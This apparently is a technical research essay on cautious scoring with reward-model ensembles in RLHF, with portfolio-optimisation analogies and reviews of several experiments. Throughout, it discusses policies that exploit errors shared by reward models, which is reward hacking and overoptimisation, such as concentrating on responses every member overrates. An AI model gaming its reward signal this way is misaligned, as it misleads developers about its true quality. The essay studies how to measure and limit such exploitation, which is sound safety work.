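The theorem does not require independent members. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) notes that it is enough for the joint distribution to stay the same when the sign of any one member's weights is flipped. A shared error breaks this symmetry, but it only makes agreement more likely. Given the shared error, the members are independent draws from a single continuous distribution. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*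 (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that Wendel's formula gives the lowest possible probability for such draws, whatever the distribution.

The spurious gains can also be large. With m = 5 members and d = 100 features, and independent standard normal weights, a step of length 1 in a direction chosen beforehand changes each member's value by noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best step of that length for the ensemble mean raises the mean by about √(d/m) = 4.5. Among the steps that raise all five values equally, the best one gains about √((d − m + 1)/m) = 4.4. Requiring equal gains therefore reduces the apparent gain by only about 2%. Because this step raises every member's value by the same amount, VaR, CVaR, the worst-member score, mean minus variance and entropic risk all rise by about 4.4, even though the change is worth nothing.

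In practice, reward models contain signal as well as noise. If the true weights have length S, about S²/(S² + d/m) of the mean's apparent gain is real. With the numbers above, half the gain is real when S² is 20. The developer cannot determine this share from how closely the members agree.

### The same problem in portfolio optimisation

Investors who choose a portfolio from a short record of returns face nearly the same mathematical problem. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, consider A assets observed over T periods. The portfolio weights must add up to one but may be negative, so the investor can sell assets short. If the investor minimises the single worst loss, the problem may have no finite solution. When returns follow a normal distribution, or any other in the broader elliptical family, Wendel's formula gives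 the probability of this, with T members and A − 1 features, because requiring the weights to add up to one removes one feature.

With two assets and two periods, one asset beats the other in both periods half the time. An investor can then sell the loser short, buy more of the winner, and raise the return in both periods without limit. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, call this a mirage of arbitrage, because the ordering may be due to chance and reverse in the next sample.

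Kondor and Varga-Haszonits prove that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, has this weakness. If portfolio u beats portfolio v in every period, then buying u and selling v has negative risk. By subadditivity and scaling, each unit of this trade added to a portfolio lowers its risk by at least a fixed amount, so no portfolio is optimal.

For large portfolios, minimising the worst loss almost always has a solution if A/T is below 1/2 and almost never does if it is above. *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, by Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, calculates the threshold for CVaR at any tail level, using a method from the physics of disordered systems. The threshold stays very close to 1/2 for tails of up to about 10% and is 0.4945 at 20%. It keeps falling as the tail widens and reaches zero when the tail includes the whole distribution, because CVaR is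 then the mean and any difference in average return is enough for an unlimited trade. Minimising the variance works up to A/T = 1.

Even when a solution exists, estimation error can make it useless. Caccioli and colleagues find that this error grows without limit as A/T approaches the threshold, and that keeping it acceptable requires unrealistically long samples for any reasonable number of assets. Assuming a Gaussian distribution and fitting its parameters reduces the required sample length, but not enough.

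A policy is analogous to a portfolio because its value under a reward model is an average over responses. That value is therefore linear in the response probabilities, just as a portfolio's return is linear in its weights. Reward models correspond to periods. With five reward models and thousands of possible responses, the ratio of responses to reward models is far above any of these thresholds.

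However, probabilities cannot be negative, so a policy cannot "sell short" a response beyond giving it zero probability, and its score cannot diverge. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that such limits hide the instability without removing it. The optimiser moves in the favourable direction until it hits a limit, and with another sample it hits a different one. Ciliberti and colleagues likewise expect the weights to swing widely, with many ending up at their limits. A policy would then drop most responses and concentrate on a few that every ensemble member happens to overrate. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits consider such a solution worse in one way than a divergent one, because it may go unnoticed.

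The analogy is weaker in two other respects. First, reward models trained on the same preferences often agree for good reason, whereas the portfolio calculations assume no real differences between the assets' returns. Second, d is the number of directions in which the members' errors vary, which isn't simply the number of parameters or possible responses. Members built on one pretrained model may differ in only a few directions. If their errors varied in just three, ten members would agree spuriously only 9% of the time. But the linear model describes small steps, and over a long training run the policy reaches new kinds of responses, where the members' errors may line up again. I don't know of a measurement of the effective d for reward-model ensembles, and without one the formula gives no usable probability for a real system.

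### What a KL limit does

A limit on KL divergence bounds the damage from all these errors, however many features there are. Suppose the ensemble's error z is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v across the starting policy's responses. For a policy whose divergence from the starting policy is K, a standard inequality, which Mhammedi and colleagues also use, says that

E[z] ≤ (K + log E₀[exp(λz)])/λ ≤ K/λ + λv/2,

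where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. The best choice of λ gives E[z] ≤ √(2vK). For best-of-N this is slightly tighter than the bound with log N. The same inequality applied to true quality limits how much quality the policy can lose.

Policies trained on noise can reach this limit. If z is normal and the developer uses a KL penalty of weight τ, the optimal policy reweights responses by exp(z/τ). This raises the average error to v/τ, which equals √(2vK) because the divergence is K = v/(2τ²). In the example with 100 features, if the features are standardised and normally distributed across responses, a step of length 1 produces a divergence of 1/2. The error of the ensemble mean has variance 100/5 = 20 across responses, so the limit is √(2 · 20 · 0.5) ≈ 4.5, which matches the gain calculated earlier for the best such step.

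But a KL limit does little to make the solution stable. In the linear model, a stricter limit shortens the step without changing its direction, so real and spurious gains shrink by the same factor. If a second developer repeats the training with five new members whose weights are also pure noise, the new direction will be almost at right angles to the old one. This is because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both policies still satisfy the same limit, and each scores well on its own ensemble.

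The limit is also usually an average over prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 0.05 could stay unchanged on 99% of prompts and have a divergence of 5 on the remaining 1%. On those prompts, the bound on the error is ten times √(2v · 0.05).

### Scoring the chosen policy on fresh members

The simplest check on selection is to score the winner with reward models that weren't used to choose it. In the worked case with 1,000 candidates, the winner's worst-member score is about 0.73 on the five members used to select it. On five fresh members, its median worst-member score is −1.13, the same as for an unselected policy. If the fresh members are posterior draws, the true value again has a one-in-six chance of lying below all of their scores. In the linear model with pure noise, fresh members' scores for the chosen direction average zero, which shows that the original members' agreement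 was spurious.

Scoring the winner on separate members leaves fewer for selection. If a developer with ten reward models used all ten to select, the winner's median worst-member score would be 0.04, which is closer to the true CVaR than 0.73 but still 1.8 too high. Splitting the ten into two groups of five gives a score free of selection effects, but when policies really differ, selecting with five members is less accurate than selecting with ten. Caccioli and colleagues mention cross-validation as a way to use a single limited sample. For an ensemble, this could mean selecting with nine members, scoring the winner on the tenth, and rotating. Each rotation may select a different policy, so the average score describes the selection procedure rather than any one policy. If the winner changes with every rotation, the developer also learns that the choice is unstable.

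Fresh scores do not remove the optimism of a tail estimate from few members, which is still about 0.6 at α = 0.1 in this case. They also do not remove any error that the fresh members share with the members used for selection. Separately pretrained models are therefore a better check than models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues showed.

A fresh member also stops being fresh once its score influences a choice. Suppose the developer rejects the winner because it scores poorly on the five fresh members, tries the next candidate, and eventually keeps the best of ten. The developer has then used those five members to select among ten candidates, and the median worst-member score of the selected policy is back at −0.21.

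## Experiments with cautious scoring of language-model outputs

Experiments on language models usually evaluate the selected response or policy with a separate measure of quality rather than with fresh ensemble members. The measure may be a gold reward model, a language model that compares answers, or a list of correct answers. It can reveal an error that all the ensemble members share, as long as it doesn't have the same error. A good result shows that cautious scoring led to better choices, but not that the cautious scores were close to the true tail values, because raising every policy's score by the same amount wouldn't change which policy is selected.

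### Averaging and caution in best-of-n sampling

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such study, using models that are small by current standards. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on these labels. The policy then generated up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they used the five reward models to select one response per prompt. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the training labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

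The experiments compared the plain mean, the worst-member score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5. With correct labels, all three reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for the five reward models used singly. With 25% of labels reversed, the gain was about 75%, and the gold score fell late in the search under the plain mean but not under either cautious score.

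The three rules nevertheless made almost equally good final choices. With reversed labels and the full 12,500 candidates, the mean's choice had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst-member score and 58.2% for mean minus variance. The standard deviation across the five single models was about one percentage point. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging rather than from caution.

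The design favours ensembles in one respect, because it cannot reveal errors that come from the annotators' habits. The gold model supplies both the training labels and the final scores, so if it overrates long answers, long answers count as good. The reversed labels can cause the same errors in all five members, which train on the same data. But the members disagreed much more after training on these labels, so part of the damage differed between members, and an ensemble can detect and reduce that part. The experiment therefore mainly tests selection among candidates when the members' errors differ at least partly.

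In Afrin and Shihab's GSM8K comparison, the worst-member score and the plain mean did about equally well. Answers were judged only on whether they were correct, which does not depend on any reward model's scores. Choosing among 32 candidates per problem put much less selection pressure on the five reward models than choosing among 12,500 would. By the √(log N) bound, a search can raise the mean's error by up to 2.6 standard deviations with 32 candidates and 4.3 with 12,500. The table gives the results for all six rules, converted from percentages into numbers of problems.

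| Rule for combining the five scores | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Worst member | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariance | 13 |

At least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 44 of the problems, but every rule picked a wrong candidate on most of those 44. The three best rules beat the mean by one problem. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.7 percentage points worse to 4.2 points better. Narrowing the interval to the size of the difference would take about 1,500 problems.

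The rules differed more clearly in how much they overstated the quality of what they chose. The best single model overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Covariance weighting was the only rule that did not overstate it more than the mean did. Its weights come from errors measured on a separate set of problems with known answers, which the worst-member score does not use.

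Both experiments also suggest that trying to pick the best member is a poor substitute for using an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab picked their single model without access to the test problems, and it came last. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise when used alone, while others with lower losses did. Ordinary validation data are therefore of little use for predicting which member will stay reliable under a search.

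### Caution during reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Cautious scoring made a bigger difference with PPO than in best-of-n sampling. The table shows how often each rule's final policy beat the policies trained on single reward models, according to the gold model, when 25% of the labels were reversed.

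| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, mean minus variance | PPO, mean | PPO, mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty added one to four points in best-of-n sampling and seven or eight points under PPO. The PPO figures are noisier, with standard deviations of three to four points across the single models, but the penalty improved scores at both sizes.

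A likely reason is that PPO keeps adapting the policy to the scores, so the policy can learn to exploit one member's mistakes. With reversed labels, the variance between members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy was trained on the plain mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty favours agreement even on responses that all members overrate, so the small growth is not independent evidence of safety. The evidence that the penalty helped comes from the gold score.

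Without a KL penalty, both cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the final gold score was considerably lower. An ensemble thus allowed the policy to move further from its starting point before reward-model errors became harmful.

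Limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point is a form of caution, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it can make reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used three values of β, the parameter that sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point: 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each resulting policy on the mean score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward hacking was 31, 43 and 146 respectively, so the most conservative policy appeared to do worst.

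The evidence for this claim is weak. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure is also fragile. It divides the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the positive differences over training. Most differences were negative, meaning that accuracy grew faster than the reward score by this definition. One reached about −3 million. The formula gives a value of that size if, for example, accuracy starts at zero and later reaches 36%, because the denominator is then only a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

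One side measurement is relevant to ensembles. The standard deviation across the three ensemble members rose from 1.80 at the lowest β to 2.09 at the highest, even though the more conservative policies' responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, so disagreement did not simply increase with distance from the data. However, all the policies were trained on the ensemble mean, so the experiment does not test a tail score.

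### Changing the number of members

Coste and colleagues compared ensembles of three, four and five members. Results improved noticeably from three to four, and in most cases four and five performed about equally well. If the members' errors are independent and normal, going from three to five members makes the worst-member score more cautious by about 0.3 standard deviations and reduces the standard error of the ensemble mean from 0.58 to 0.45 standard deviations. Adding members makes the plain mean more accurate but no more cautious, so comparing the worst-member score with it could separate the two effects. Coste and colleagues describe the same levelling-off for all three rules, which suggests that accuracy accounts for at least part of the improvement.

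Comparing one ensemble of each size can also mislead because the added member may be better than the rest. An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab had a similar problem. It used the held-out Llama reward model to compare their four-member panel with one particular reward model. For responses from two small language models, the panel overstated the quality of its choices by 33% and 46% less than the single model did, but its shortfall from the best available candidate was only 10% and 16% smaller. A panel can thus give much less inflated scores while choosing only slightly better responses, though part of both differences may come from which models were on the panel.

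Their later audit removed this confusion by testing all 31 panels that five reward models can form, so that each model counts equally in the average for every panel size. Selecting with the full panel gave correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting with single models (interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it clearly reduced the overstatement. The evidence is therefore stronger for using several reward models instead of one than for using any cautious rule instead of the mean.

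*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* varies the number of policies in an ensemble. Each policy in its method, PEPO, learns by a modified form of DPO from its own share of the preference data, so adding policies leaves less data for each. Apart from the baseline adjustment described earlier, the combined policy gives a response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The lowest probabilities are 10%, 30% and 10%, which become 20%, 60% and 20% after rescaling. The combined policy therefore makes the second response the most likely, although neither member ranks it first. Averaging the two members' probabilities would make it the least likely.

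A developer can sample from this combined policy by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled member gives it. In the example, half of all draws are accepted. When the members disagree strongly, most draws are rejected and generation becomes slow. The larger experiments therefore use a faster approximation that combines the members at each token instead of over whole responses. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this approximation.

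The experiments trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and evaluated them with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare each answer with one from the starting model. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then fell considerably. Under PEPO, it rose and then levelled off once the ensemble had two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger ensembles made both 7-billion-parameter models worse.

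Splitting the data should cause such a decline. If the members' errors are independent and each one's variance is inversely proportional to the member's share of the data, the expected lowest estimate is 0.80 below the truth for two members, 1.47 for three and 2.60 for five. The unit is the standard deviation of the error of a model trained on all the data. If every member could train on all the data and still make independent errors, the figures would be 0.56, 0.85 and 1.16. Splitting also makes the lowest estimate noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.17 for two members and 1.50 for five. This extra noise can change which response scores highest, whereas lowering every response's score by the same amount would not.

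PEPO also did better than two other methods for preventing overoptimisation. Its win rate was 76.1% for the Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for the other methods, and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Each figure comes from the method's best pass over the data. If the best passes were chosen using the same test, all the figures are somewhat too high, although probably by similar amounts.

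### A theorem about falling below the reference

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward estimates unchanged and instead restrict changes to a response's probability more tightly when its reward is uncertain. Let R̂ be the estimated rewards for all prompts and responses, σ² their error variances, and d = π − π₀ the change from the reference policy. The ordinary policy maximises R̂ · d while keeping the sum of d² below a limit. The cautious policy limits the sum of σ²d² instead.

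Their theorem states that the cautious policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to have a true value at or below the reference policy's. An example with two prompts, each with two responses, shows why. Suppose that on both prompts, each unit of probability moved from the first response to the second raises the true value by 1. The developer estimates these gains as g₁ and g₂, with independent normal errors that have standard deviations of 1 and 3.

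The ordinary policy moves probability in proportion to g₁ and g₂, so its true gain is proportional to g₁ + g₂. This sum has mean 2 and standard deviation √10, and it is negative with probability 26%. The cautious policy divides each estimate by its variance, so its true gain is proportional to g₁ + g₂/9. That sum has mean 1.11 and standard deviation 1.05, and it is negative with probability 15%. In general, with r* for the true rewards, the two probabilities are

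Φ(−Σr*² / √(Σσ²r*²)) for the ordinary policy and Φ(−√(Σr*²/σ²)) for the cautious one.

The second is never larger, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If all the variances are equal, the two policies move in the same direction and the probabilities are equal.

The proof allows d to be any vector, but probabilities must add up to one for every prompt and cannot be negative. The result still holds when probabilities must add up to one, because dividing by the variances still gives the best signal-to-noise ratio among the changes that satisfy this requirement. The proof does not cover the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative, which matters when a change would reduce a probability that is already close to zero.

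The assumptions about the errors are more restrictive. The theorem requires them to be independent and Gaussian, and a tendency to overrate lists would violate this. The developer must also know their variances, and the method can do harm if these are wrong. If the developer in the example swapped the two variances, the chance of falling below the reference would be 36%, which is worse than ignoring the uncertainty. A variance estimated from ten ensemble members has a relative standard error of 47% even under ideal conditions, so some mistakes of this kind are likely.

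Banerjee and Gopalan also simulated the two policies with 1,000 possible responses. When the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, the standard deviation of the true return was 0.04 for the cautious policy and 0.13 for the ordinary one. When they ranged from 70 to 100, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the step, because for the comparison they multiply the cautious policy's limit by the smallest variance, which keeps it closer to the reference. If the variances are evenly spread and noise dominates the estimates, the cautious step is about a third as long as the ordinary one in the first setting and nine tenths as long in the second, nearly the same as the ratios of the standard deviations. A shorter step reduces the spread of any policy's returns but doesn't change the chance of falling below the reference, which depends only on the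 direction of the step.

### The tail of 40 trained policies

For the test on language models, Banerjee and Gopalan built ten reward models that share one frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. The reward models differ only in their linear heads, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

Banerjee and Gopalan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which continued the first few words of film reviews with up to ten tokens. They trained each cautious policy with PPO on the score of a single head and used the ensemble only for the standard deviation that weights the KL penalty. Four runs for each head gave 40 cautious policies. They compared these with policies from ordinary PPO, tuning the penalties so that both kinds moved about equally far from GPT-2. The measure of each policy was the average score that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave its outputs on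 held-out prompts.

The cautious policies had a mean score of 0.22 and a variance of 0.012, compared with 0.34 and 0.06 for ordinary PPO. The untrained reference had a mean of 0.19. When Banerjee and Gopalan repeated the experiment with 100 policies of each kind, the reference mean was 0.15. The last two columns of the table are approximations based on the reported means and variances, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

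| Policies | Mean | Variance | 10% CVaR | Chance of falling below the reference mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 40 policies | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 39% |
| Ordinary, 40 policies | 0.34 | 0.060 | −0.09 | 27% |
| Cautious, 100 policies | 0.41 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 2% |
| Ordinary, 100 policies | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.09 | 8% |

In the first run, the cautious policies have better CVaR than ordinary PPO but are more likely to fall below the reference, which is the event the theorem concerns. They vary less, but their mean is only 0.03 above the reference, so even a small drop can put them below it. Ordinary PPO has a higher mean and falls below the reference less often, but it tends to fall further when it does. On these figures, a developer who wants to avoid any decline would choose ordinary PPO, while one who fears a severe decline would choose the cautious method.

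The data support neither preference firmly. Only four of the 40 policies lie in the worst tenth, which is hardly enough to confirm that the tail has a normal shape. Even if the tail is normal, the standard errors are large relative to the differences: about 0.07 for the difference of 0.12 in CVaR, and about 8 points for the difference of 12 points in the chance of falling below the reference. These standard errors also treat the policies as independent, although each head produced four of them.

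In the second run, the cautious policies do better on both measures. The cautious mean rose from 0.22 to 0.41 between the runs, too large a change to be explained by its expected sampling error of about 0.02. The variance of the reference's score also rose, from 0.002 to 0.012, although GPT-2 had not changed. Something about the training or evaluation probably differed, so pooling the two runs would not give a more reliable answer.

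This CVaR also measures a different tail from CVaR over a reward-model ensemble. One judge scores all the training runs, and the CVaR is the average score of the worst tenth. A developer who can afford only one training run has reason to care about it, but it doesn't show how any one of these policies would score under the least favourable plausible reward functions.

### How a study could measure the accuracy of CVaR

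None of these five studies varies α or measures how accurately an ensemble estimates a policy's CVaR. The closest equivalents to α are the number of ensemble members and the penalty weight λ. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, which is useful to a developer who only needs to choose responses. But different values of λ imply very different tail values for the same response, and these cannot all be right, so a high quality score is little evidence that the tail estimate is accurate.

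A direct test would need a population of reward models large enough for a researcher to calculate CVaR directly. Small reward heads on a frozen language model take little enough compute to train by the thousand. The researcher would compute a policy's 10% CVaR over 1,000 heads, then repeatedly draw five heads at random and compare the lowest of their values with that CVaR. If the values are normally distributed, the lowest of five should exceed the CVaR by 0.59 standard deviations on average, and the test would show whether the gap is similar for real reward models. Repeating the test on policies selected with the same five heads would measure the additional effect of selection.

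A rough version of this test could use the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task. These models form 53,130 possible groups of five, but the test would be rough because the worst tenth of 25 models is only two and a half models. The models come from five pretraining runs, so a researcher could also compare groups from one run with groups that span all five. If groups from a single run give tail values that are much too high, part of the error comes from what their members share. Neither version of the test would detect an error common to all the models.
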